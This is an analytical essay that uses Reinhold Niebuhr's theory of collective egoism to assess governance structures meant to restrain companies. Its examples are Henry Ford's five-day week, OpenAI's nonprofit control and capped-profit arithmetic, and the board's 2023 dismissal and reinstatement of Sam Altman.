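# Nonprofit, capped-profit and public-benefit structures as checks on corporate egoism

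## Niebuhr on group selfishness, and what would count as a check

Several AI companies have adopted legal structures meant to keep the pursuit of money from overriding a public purpose. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and in 2019 added a business that capped what investors could earn. Anthropic gave trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect most of its board. xAI registered as a public benefit corporation (PBC) but later gave up that form. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' money against the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Older experiments outside AI include the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board after Unilever bought it, and some large Danish companies that are controlled by foundations.

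Whether such arrangements work is partly a legal question and partly a version of an older question about what makes any powerful group behave well. Reinhold Niebuhr (1892–1971), an American Protestant minister and theologian, was pessimistic. He argued that groups are more selfish than the people in them and yield more to opposing power than to conscience. His position is called Christian realism, the school of Christian social thought that takes self-interest to be permanent and seeks justice through power as well as persuasion.

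Niebuhr's argument draws on the doctrine of original sin, which holds that every human being leans toward self-love. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* places that doctrine at the centre of his attempt to rebuild the philosophical case for democracy. A reader who rejects the doctrine can still follow most of the argument, because Niebuhr supports it largely with observations about nations, classes and employers. Many of the people he criticized were on his own side. American Protestants of the social gospel movement hoped to reform industrial society by bringing Christian love into it. Religion Online's *The Making of a Christian Realist* recounts that Niebuhr faulted them, along with messianic Marxists, for assuming that benevolence would improve society automatically.

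He came to this view in Detroit, where he was pastor of Bethel Evangelical Church from 1915 to 1928, while the car industry grew around him. Few people there saw much of a problem. Businessmen went to church and ministers preached the gospel of business, according to the introduction to *Reinhold Niebuhr on Christianity in Detroit*, a textbook selection from his diary. In EBSCO's account of his career, Niebuhr blamed social structure, since Detroit's industrialists were no less moral in their personal relations than the average labourer. If so, making the owners more decent would do little to make their factories less harsh.

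### Why good intentions do not restrain groups

Niebuhr set out the full argument in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). Most of his examples are nations, races and economic classes, so applying the argument to a single company extends it, though not by much, since the book repeatedly discusses the owners of industry.

Niebuhr begins by conceding that individuals can be moral. They have natural sympathy, they can see a neighbour's need, and reason lets them notice when they are favouring themselves. They sometimes put someone else's interest first. He does not think such morality is common or pure, but his argument is about how these same people behave when they act together, so it depends on this concession.

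Sympathy works best face to face, and a large group meets most of the people it affects at a distance, through markets, armies or paperwork. A group is also worse than an individual at criticizing itself. A person can privately wonder whether they did wrong, but in a company somebody has to raise that doubt out loud, and colleagues will often hear it as disloyalty. Niebuhr concluded that every human group has less reason with which to check its impulses than its members have, and so "more unrestrained egoism".

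The members' modest wishes for income, security or standing also align, and they combine into a stronger shared impulse. Niebuhr called this group selfishness "collective egoism" and held that it was stronger and less open to conscience than the selfishness of individual members.

Loyalty then makes group selfishness worse, and this part of Niebuhr's argument matters most for a company with a mission. A soldier who gives up comfort and safety for a country is behaving unselfishly, and the country uses that unselfishness for its own aims. "The unselfishness of individuals makes for the selfishness of nations", Niebuhr wrote. The soldier feels no guilt because serving feels like a sacrifice, which it is. Loyalty also gives people an outlet for ambitions they would be embarrassed to pursue in their own name, since it is respectable to want power for one's country or firm. If this is right, hiring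 idealists does not solve the problem, and may just give the group harder-working staff for whatever it was going to do anyway.

Groups also deceive themselves. Privileged classes persuade themselves that their privileges are a fair reward for services everyone needs, and nations persuade themselves that they go to war for civilization. Niebuhr thought that people mostly believe the stories they tell. He did not expect education to cure the habit, because cleverer people make better excuses.

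Niebuhr concluded that relations between groups are more political than ethical. What one group concedes to another depends on how much power each has, at least as much as on who has the better claim. A strong group that exploits a weak one will continue until, in his phrase, "power is raised against it". He thought persuasion could help, because conscience can soften a conflict and win allies for the weaker side, but he did not expect conscience to be enough on its own. He admired Gandhi's campaigns, which he described as coercion with less hatred than usual.

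Niebuhr supports his argument with historical examples that he picked himself, and it would be hard to measure a group's selfishness against its members' in any case. Critics have disputed the contrast, and some groups do have habits of review, such as audits and appeals, that individuals lack. Niebuhr later thought he had been too kind to individuals. In 1965 he repeated with approval a young friend's suggestion that the book should have been called *The Not So Moral Man in His Less Moral Communities*. That narrows the gap between person and group but hardly weakens the practical conclusion, because individuals who are worse than he first thought need more restraint.

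### Henry Ford's five-day week

Niebuhr's own corporate example was the carmaker Henry Ford. In the autumn of 1926, Ford announced that his factories would work only five days a week, and much of the public took it as a gift. *Another Ford Fallacy*, a newspaper editorial written about two weeks later, complained that industrial idealists were again hailing Ford as the workers' saviour, believing that he would give workers six days' pay for five days' work. It cited reports from Detroit that Ford's plants had already been on a five-day week for about six months, out of necessity, and that only a small percentage of the workers had received raises, all of them slight.

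Niebuhr, still preaching in Detroit, wrote about the subject in *The Christian Century*, a Protestant magazine, in "How Philanthropic Is Henry Ford?" (December 1926) and "Ford's Five-Day Week Shrinks" (June 1927). He complained that the public was crediting Ford with generosity for a policy that left many workers with less money. Pay figures from Ford's earlier trial of a five-day week, in 1922, show how that could happen. According to a press survey from that year, in Teaching American History's *Henry Ford's Five Day Week*, his employees were paid on a basis of $6 a day. At that rate, weekly pay falls from $36 for six days to $30 for five, a cut of one-sixth, unless the employer raises the daily rate to $7.20.

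Ford openly expected to benefit. The Spectator (1926), a British weekly, reported his explanation that workers with more free time would buy more of his goods, but suspected that stiffer competition in a slowing car market was the bigger reason. It also relayed the point that Ford was not raising the rates for piece-work, where pay depends on output, so the men would have to work harder during the five days to earn their old wages, while the company would save half a day's overheads if production held up. The magazine still thought the men came out ahead, because a free Saturday was "well worth sweating for".

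That verdict is fair enough, and it means the five-day week was not a fraud. It served Ford's interest and may well have served his workers' too. Niebuhr objected to treating the policy as evidence of Ford's conscience, when the company's interest explained it about as well. Judging companies by their good deeds is difficult in general, because an observer can learn very little from a profitable good deed about what the company would do if it were not profitable.

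A harder case came in May 1927, when Ford stopped making the Model T and took months to retool its plants for the successor. In his Detroit diary, published as *Leaves from the Notebook of a Tamed Cynic* (1929), Niebuhr estimated that the new car had cost Ford's workers at least $50 million in lost wages over the year. The company had a cash reserve of about $250 million, and he wanted to know why nobody was asking it to provide for the men it had laid off.

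Niebuhr argued more generally in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* that philanthropy combines real pity with a display of power, which is why powerful people would sooner be generous than just. He had a similar complaint about churches, which, according to Religion Online's *Love and Justice*, tend to offer kindness where the main institutions of society ought to be just. Generosity leaves the decision with the employer, who can withdraw it at any time, while an enforceable contract gives the worker a claim that doesn't depend on the employer's goodwill.

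### What does restrain them

In 1935 Congress passed a law protecting the right to organize, but Ford still fought the union. Its workers got their first union contract in 1941, after a strike closed the company's River Rouge plant. Winning it took both an opponent able to hurt the company and a government willing to back the rules. This is close to the general theory Niebuhr worked out in the second volume of *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, the Gifford Lectures he gave at the University of Edinburgh between 1938 and 1940.

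He had not changed his mind about the need for opposing power. He argued that weakness invites domination, so the surest protection is for the parties to be roughly equal in strength. He did not like this much, because two sides that hold each other in check are in tension, which is conflict that has not broken out yet. Left alone, a balance of power drifts toward anarchy, and one that holds may preserve whatever inequality was there when it formed. Law & Liberty notes that Niebuhr occasionally disparaged the concept but ended up relying on it considerably.

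Niebuhr ranked government above a bare balance of power because a central authority, unlike rival powers, can arbitrate, enforce a settlement, and strengthen a party that is too weak to defend itself. But no government is impartial. The people who run it belong to some class or party, and they easily come to treat opposition to themselves as an attack on order itself, which leads to tyranny.

Niebuhr wanted a balance between an authority strong enough to govern and subjects strong enough to resist it. He compared tyranny and anarchy to Scylla and Charybdis, the monster and the whirlpool on either side of the strait in the *Odyssey*, and warned that a crew that watches only one will probably perish by the other. The balance does not last, because strength shifts from one party to another. An arrangement that suited one decade stops working in the next, often without anybody having broken a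 rule. Niebuhr expected people to keep adjusting it forever, and on theological grounds he gave up on any final fulfilment within history.

Niebuhr's *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944) applies these ideas to democracy. His "children of darkness" are moral cynics, who recognize no law beyond their own interest. His "children of light" are idealists, who believe that self-interest should answer to something higher. The cynics are shrewd because they know how strong self-interest is, while the idealists underestimate it, especially in themselves. Niebuhr wanted the idealists to borrow the cynics' shrewdness without their malice, to "beguile, deflect, harness and restrain self-interest, individual and collective".

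Only the last of the four verbs, "restrain", is about stopping anyone. Harnessing self-interest means putting it to good use, as a company does when it offers investors a large but limited return. A company whose trustees can fire the chief executive has a means of restraining that person. Many of the structures in use at AI companies do some of each, and their defenders do not always say which one they have in mind.

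Niebuhr's strongest point for company design is in the foreword to the same book. Defenders of strong rulers say that people are too selfish to govern themselves, and Niebuhr replies that this pessimism "is not consistent", because they fail to apply it to the ruler. If people tend to treat others unjustly, giving them power will make the tendency worse, which is why he calls "irresponsible and uncontrolled power" the greatest source of injustice. A founder who distrusts shareholders and therefore puts himself beyond their reach is exempting himself in the same way, as are trustees whom nobody can hold to account.

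Niebuhr's argument is an imperfect fit for these companies because the opposing power in his examples comes from outside, as when workers organized against Ford. An AI company that sets up a board of guardians creates its own check, writes the guardians' powers and usually picks the first of them. On a strict reading of *Moral Man and Immoral Society*, this should fail, since groups are bad at restraining themselves. But Niebuhr also thought that human beings have a real capacity for justice, and that democracy would be impossible without it. People might use that capacity early on, while the sums are small, to set up a power that can resist them later. His theory therefore does not rule the attempt out, but it gives reasons to examine closely whether the new power can stand up to the people who created it.

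### Investors' selfishness, and the organization's own

A few legal terms help describe who has power over whom. A director sits on the board, which oversees a company and appoints and dismisses its chief executive. A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully in someone else's interest instead of one's own, and directors owe this duty to their company. A share class is a set of shares with the same rights. A company can give one class ten votes a share and another none, or let one class choose particular directors. A charity is an organization that exists for a public purpose, has no owners and may not pay out its surplus to insiders. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief law officer, supervises charities and can sue to protect their assets. A trust is an arrangement in which trustees hold property or powers that they must use for other people's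 benefit or for a stated purpose.

In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, and most proposals for restraining a company start from the fear of what shareholders will want. If safety testing delays a product by six months, shareholders lose money, and they can press the directors to skip the testing or elect directors who will. The usual remedies are to limit investors' returns, to require directors by law to weigh other interests, or to give votes to someone who holds no shares.

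But an organization can be selfish without pressure from investors, as Ford's company illustrates. The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders, sued Ford for larger dividends and won in 1919. Ford then bought out every shareholder outside his own family. By 1926, when Niebuhr was writing, the company had no outside investors who could make demands of it. Niebuhr attacked the conduct of a firm that answered to its founder, who had a high opinion of his own benevolence.

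Unlike the investors' selfishness, the organization's shows up as a wish to grow, to survive, to be first, and to have the respect of people who matter, none of which requires a dividend. Leaders who sincerely believe in a mission may feel these desires more strongly than cynics would, because they have a moral reason for them. They can argue that if the technology is dangerous and their people are the careful ones, the world benefits from their staying ahead, and so from whatever keeps them ahead. Niebuhr saw this reasoning in the rising middle classes of Europe, who "mistook [their] own progress for the progress of the world". The reasoning might be correct in a particular case, but the people judging whether it is correct are the ones who stand to gain from it.

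Investors and the organization often want the same thing, because growth requires capital and investors profit from growth. Employees who hold shares have interests on both sides. But sometimes those interests conflict, for instance when investors want their money back and the leadership wants to spend it on a larger data centre. The investors are then an opposing power in Niebuhr's sense, whatever their motives, because they can demand accounts, refuse more money, and vote the directors out.

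A structure may therefore restrain the selfishness of investors while freeing that of the organization. Suppose a company, to protect its mission, takes away its shareholders' votes and gives them to a committee of the founder's friends. Investors can no longer force the company to cut corners, but they also can't stop the founder from doing so, and the friends may not want to. The first effect alone makes the reform look like a gain for the public, but anyone who shares Niebuhr's view of rulers would first want to know what had replaced the shareholders.

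### Five questions to ask of any structure

Niebuhr never drew up a test for company charters. The following questions are an application of his texts, and not something that he wrote:

1. Who can stop the company?
2. Can the people whom they stop remove that power?
3. Does the holder of the power have its own votes, information, staff and money?
4. Can outsiders see the power and enforce it?
5. Has it ever produced a costly decision?

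The opening question is meant to distinguish a check from good advice. A check is a power to stop or change what the company does, held by someone other than those who run it. An ethics committee that writes memos to the chief executive is not a check, and neither is a mission statement unless someone has both the right and a reason to act on it. The answer should also name what that person can stop. The power to elect directors is real, but it works slowly and may be of little use against a decision the company will make within days.

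Because these companies designed their own checks, it matters who can remove the guardians. Lawyers can write an override into the founding documents, a rule that lets shareholders, founders or employees amend, overrule or end a guardian's powers. An override may be sensible, since trustees can turn out to be foolish or corrupt, and Niebuhr would not want them beyond all control. But if the override belongs to the people the guardians are supposed to restrain, rather than to a third party such as a court, the guardians can say no only as long as those people tolerate it. Staff who threaten to leave all at once, or an investor who threatens to withhold the next payment, may get the same result without changing the charter.

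The question about votes, information, staff and money comes from Niebuhr's insistence that only actual strength balances strength. Suppose a company has a mission guardian, a person or body placed there to protect its purpose, with power to overrule investors. The guardian can formally block a product launch, but she meets four times a year, learns about the launch from slides prepared by the chief executive's office, and has no engineer of her own to check them. If she wants a legal opinion, she has to rely on the company's lawyers. However independent-minded she is, she could still have no grounds for blocking the launch.

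Niebuhr's view of central authority is the reason to involve outsiders. Two parties inside a company can settle their differences at the public's expense, and guardians may grow fond of the people they watch over. An attorney general, a court or a regulator can hold them to the terms if the terms are public and somebody has legal standing, the right to bring a case. Outsiders therefore cannot enforce a secret agreement, or a published promise that nobody can sue over. Publicity still has some force because breaking a promise in public is embarrassing, though Ford's reputation suggests that the embarrassment is not always great.

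The last thing to examine is the company's record of costly decisions, meaning decisions that harm its own money, growth or standing and that it would not have taken without the check. Both conditions are needed. Ford's five-day week may have been good for his workers, but it also saved on overheads and brought a great deal of praise, so it is poor evidence of restraint. A company might also give up a profitable product because its leaders had scruples of their own, which would be to their credit but would not be evidence that the structure works.

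This question is the hardest to answer fairly, because nobody can rerun a company's history without its trustees. A check may also work by deterrence, because managers don't propose what they know the guardians will refuse. A power that has never been used could therefore be either effective or worthless. Evidence that can separate the two has to come from minutes, court filings, people who were in the room, or an occasion when the company badly wanted to do something that someone else had the right to refuse.

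## OpenAI's nonprofit control and capped profit, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI's founders tried to avoid the selfishness of investors by having no investors. In December 2015 a group including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever announced a nonprofit research laboratory. They were worried about Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most human work. According to *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025), an open letter to two state attorneys general, the founders believed that a business answerable to shareholders must not build AGI. Their private motives later became an issue in court, but their public reasoning was simple. Altman told an interviewer in 2015, "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, *Novel Corporate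 Governance Structures*, 2025).

In an early email to Musk, Altman proposed that five people govern OpenAI and decide among themselves what was good for the world whenever that was not obvious. Fan and Nguyen doubt that the founders had the expertise to judge this. On Niebuhr's view of rulers, it would also be a problem that nobody could overrule the five, even if they were experts.

### The Charter

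In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and stated OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would consider the mission fulfilled even if its work only helped others achieve this. It said its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and backers.

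OpenAI also promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Keeping that promise would be about as large a sacrifice as a laboratory could make. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival was close enough, safe enough and well-meaning enough, and competitors seldom judge each other that favorably. The Charter gave no outsider a right to dispute the judgment, and humanity can't sue to enforce a fiduciary duty. The duty that the attorneys general could enforce was the one the nonprofit's directors owed to its charitable purpose under state law.

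OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. That is plausible, though Niebuhr distrusted this kind of reasoning. OpenAI had therefore promised to leave the AI race while also giving itself a continuing reason not to fall behind.

OpenAI could also reword its promises. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement across nine annual tax filings, the last of which dropped every reference to safety. Index.vn reports that the principles OpenAI published in 2026 replaced many of the Charter's commitments with suggestions to the whole industry.

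### Why it took investors after all

The founders' backers had announced $1 billion in support, but Hedley and colleagues put the donations OpenAI raised at $130.5 million. Musk left the board in February 2018 and stopped funding the laboratory. Its researchers were finding that their most impressive results came from using far more computing power. Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment", according to TechCrunch. Altman later recalled someone summarizing the dilemma as "not enough will happen" if OpenAI was a nonprofit and "too much will happen" if it was a for-profit.

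OpenAI had no shareholders to force this on it. The organization itself wanted to be at the forefront, and it then sought shareholders. A defender can reply, perhaps rightly, that a laboratory without enough computing power would have had no influence over how AGI turned out.

### Who controlled whom

In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that would employ most of its staff, then about 100 people (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership, a business in which a general partner makes the decisions while limited partners supply money or work and share in the profits. Investors and employees were the limited partners.

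The nonprofit's board kept ultimate control of OpenAI, even as some of the entities below it were rearranged over the years. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes a structure in which the nonprofit wholly owned a management company, OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the for-profit business.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that OpenAI's board chose its own successors. Investors could not elect or remove directors. The legal scholar Gad Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that OpenAI's 2016 bylaws reportedly gave the board the exclusive right to appoint and dismiss its members, though he could not establish how long those provisions lasted.

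The directors owed their duties to the mission. The partnership's main obligation was to the Charter, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this obligation came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI put this warning in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. In a later version, it advised investors to view their investment in the spirit of a donation.

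OpenAI added two rules about conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including any payout to investors and employees. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company.

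These rules were strict for a start-up, where investors usually get board seats and vetoes. But they left a gap by defining conflicts of interest only in financial terms. A chief executive who owned no shares could vote on such questions under the announced wording, however much he wanted the company to grow. Altman nearly fit this description. OpenAI's website, as Fan and Nguyen quote it, said he held no equity directly and had only a small indirect interest through an investment fund.

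### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed more than $13 billion by early 2024. Fan and Nguyen note that much of this came as cloud computing instead of cash. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote. According to GeekWire, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in May 2023 that Microsoft had "a noncontrolling interest" and that a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI.

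OpenAI did not publish the contract, so what is known about the order of profit payouts comes from outside accounts. *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, a reconstruction by the analyst firm Sacra, puts the earliest investors and employees first, up to their caps. Microsoft then receives most of the profits until it has recovered its $13 billion, and continues to share in them until it reaches its own cap. The technology writer M.G. Siegler gives Microsoft's share as 75% at first and 49% later. At 75%, OpenAI would have to distribute about $17.3 billion at that stage for Microsoft to recover its $13 billion. The nonprofit's claim to whatever exceeded the caps came last.

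OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft, and the nonprofit's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI. After that, Microsoft's licence and commercial terms would not cover the new systems. On paper this was the board's strongest power, since with a single decision it could keep the most valuable technology from OpenAI's largest investor.

The board's power to withhold AGI from Microsoft may have been much weaker in practice. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a December 2024 report about an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the two companies. The agreement defined AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which totaled about $100 billion. If the report is accurate, the board could not withhold a dangerous or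 historic system from Microsoft merely because the system met the Charter's definition of AGI. The companies appear to have ended the clause in April 2026.

### The arithmetic of the cap

OpenAI capped returns for its first-round investors at 100 times their investment. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and any returns above that would go to the nonprofit.

| Value of the $10 million stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
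|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The nonprofit thus held something like a call option, a right that pays out only if a price passes a set level. That level was very high, since multiplying money by 100 in ten years requires a return of about 58% a year.

If an early investor's share of OpenAI never shrank, the cap would cost that investor nothing until the company was worth more than 100 times its value when the investor bought in. That starting value is uncertain, but guesses of $1 billion and $3 billion put the threshold at $100 billion and $300 billion. New investors normally dilute old ones, however. If later rounds halved the early investor's share, the thresholds would double to $200 billion and $600 billion.

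The estimate is rough because it treats profit shares as ordinary stock and ignores the order of payment, but it is good enough to compare with OpenAI's actual valuations. Fan and Nguyen report deals that valued the company at $80 billion or more in February 2024 and at $157 billion in October 2024. OpenAI's valuation had therefore not reached even the lowest of these thresholds by the end of 2023, and the cap applied to the money investors received rather than to the value of their shares on paper.

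TechCrunch made much the same complaint on the day of the announcement and suggested that a limit of 10 or 20 times might have been enough. OpenAI answered that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. Under the reported $100 billion total, if OpenAI one day distributed $1 trillion and those early investors were the only other claimants, they would get $100 billion and the nonprofit $900 billion. If it distributed $100 billion, there would be no excess for the nonprofit. The cap was therefore close to irrelevant, even if OpenAI became a great success, unless AGI made it richer than any company in history.

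### How the cap changed

OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, and it negotiated each multiple separately. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what became public about the caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", apparently for new investments. Weiss cites a rumour that Microsoft's first $1 billion had a cap of 20 times, which would allow Microsoft a return of up to $20 billion.

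A lower multiple is not necessarily a stricter limit, because later investors buy at a higher price. OpenAI was worth roughly $30 billion in early 2023, judging by the deal that nearly tripled its value a year later. An investor who bought in at that valuation with a 10-times cap would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, as would an investor who bought in at $3 billion with a 100-times cap.

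A bigger change came in 2023, when *The Information* and *The Economist* reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this publicly when the forum post appeared. If the increases compound, the $1 billion limit in the example passes $2 billion after four increases and $6 billion after ten. If the $3 billion stake keeps the same value, the nonprofit's part falls from $2 billion to about $14 million after six increases and to nothing after seven. A stake below its cap would have to grow faster than 20% a year for the nonprofit ever to receive anything from it.

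In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it might "update our implementation as the world changes" while remaining committed to the mission, which left it room to change the cap's terms. Because the cap was a set of private contracts, the public had no say in the new terms and little chance of learning about them. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

### What the design left alone

Under the 2019 structure, investors gave up the right to choose directors, any claim that managers should put their returns first, and the profits above their caps. McDonnell and Rozenshtein regard control over who sits on the board as a much stronger protection than a benefit corporation's statement of purpose, and that seems right. The board was a full check because it could dismiss the chief executive and no shareholder could vote it out for doing so.

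Weiss is more sceptical, especially about the cap. A large technology company may invest to get early access to new systems or to sell its own services, and a cap on its profit share does not limit those gains. Microsoft could earn money by supplying OpenAI with computing power whether or not it reached its cap. Weiss also argues that capped investors have less reason to accept a loss today for a larger gain later, including a loss for the sake of safety. This argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose first investors were so far from their cap that it can hardly have affected their behaviour. Nearer the cap, it could help or harm safety, since an investor with little more to gain also has less reason to gamble.

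The structure did much less to restrain the people running the company. Managers kept day-to-day control, knew far more about the technology than the outside directors did, and gained standing as the company did. Because the board was independent of shareholders, no shareholder could hold it accountable if it grew too close to management. Only the attorneys general could do that, and they would first have to learn of the problem. In this respect OpenAI resembled Ford's company after the buyout, except that OpenAI had a board of mostly part-time outsiders.

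Employees also had capped profit shares, although their exact terms are unclear. The typical researcher could hope to become rich long before reaching any cap, so the structure gave staff much the same interest in growth as investors. The voting rule kept that interest out of board decisions only. Staff had no board votes, but they could leave together and take their knowledge to a competitor, as most of them threatened to do when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

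## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Hardly anyone disputed the board's legal right to dismiss him, and investors could not vote the directors out.

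Early accounts of the dismissal relied heavily on leaks. In the spring of 2026, several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission, and their testimony corrects parts of those accounts.

### Why the directors acted

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked for OpenAI, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. A majority required four votes, so the three outsiders needed an insider's vote to remove Altman.

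Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited until most directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, and that several departures from the board had made it feasible to remove him. The outside directors then asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote them a 52-page memo, using mostly screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

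The outside directors had their own complaints, many of them about not being informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts" about what Altman was telling them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

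Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). The directors' vagueness in 2023 had encouraged conspiracy theories, but they said under oath that they dismissed Altman because they believed he was preventing them from supervising him.

One of the more serious accusations remains uncertain. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever had raised the matter in his memo, but conceded in the deposition that he had relied on Murati's word and did not know whether a review had taken place.

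### From dismissal to reinstatement

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday, November 16, and named Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (The Verge, 2026). They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of the dismissal. He testified that he asked directors for their reasons and got no clear answers, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of OpenAI's staff, as The American Bazaar reports from the same testimony.

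Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever said that he was very unhappy about the idea, and that the other directors were more supportive. He remembered Toner as the most supportive. He said practical obstacles soon ended the proposal. Toner has disputed his account, according to Marketing AI Institute.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be contrary to the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying it could be consistent with the mission. Her position was defensible under the Charter, which allowed for the mission to succeed through other people's work. But she was also telling the executives that the board might accept the loss of their company.

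McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Murati had also turned against the decision to dismiss Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 text messages that she and Altman exchanged over 14 hours from Sunday evening. In them she confirmed that D'Angelo knew she had rehired Altman. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, and issued a statement calling its decision to dismiss Altman the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman.

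By Monday OpenAI's employees were signing a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated them. More than 750 people eventually signed, about 97% of a staff that Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts at 770. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, although he had backed Altman's dismissal four days earlier.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers also joined.

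### Altman's account, and the law firm's

Altman denies that the board dismissed him for lying. He testified to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), and said he went back because he loved the mission and what the company had built. He compared returning to running into a burning building. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* adds that, by his account, the board invited him back. This fits the text messages in which he asked Murati why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. He also told her he would still walk away if that would help.

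But Altman set the conditions that the old directors leave and that the new board be one that "would work with me". The jury also saw texts in which he and Nadella discussed possible directors. Altman, whom the board was supposed to supervise, and Microsoft, an investor with no vote, therefore both had a say in who joined the board.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the dismissal followed a loss of trust between Altman and the board, and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond,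 and that they had not expected to destabilize the company. The new board expressed confidence in Altman and returned him to his seat on the board.

Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the process. He called it "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. In his memo, he had named several people the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no attempt to contact them and had not thought to speak to them himself.

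The finding about safety needs more qualification. The directors do not seem to have thought a particular product was about to hurt someone, but some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety approvals. If a part-time board learns about safety mainly from the chief executive, losing trust in him is a safety problem. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified for Musk's side, said that the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened worried her most.

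### What each side had

TIME reported that Altman's dismissal seemed likely to sink a valuation of more than $80 billion. The directors were therefore willing to act against the company's financial interest, as well as against its chief executive, but they could not make the decision last.

| Resource | The four directors | Altman, his allies and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A majority that nobody could legally remove | Two board seats before the dismissal, none after it |
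| Staff | An interim chief executive who wanted Altman back | More than 750 of about 770 employees |
| Computing power | A contract with Microsoft | Microsoft's servers and its licence to OpenAI's technology |
| Cash | OpenAI's own funds | Microsoft's money |
| Public explanation | A charge of poor candour, without examples | A simple story about a coup |

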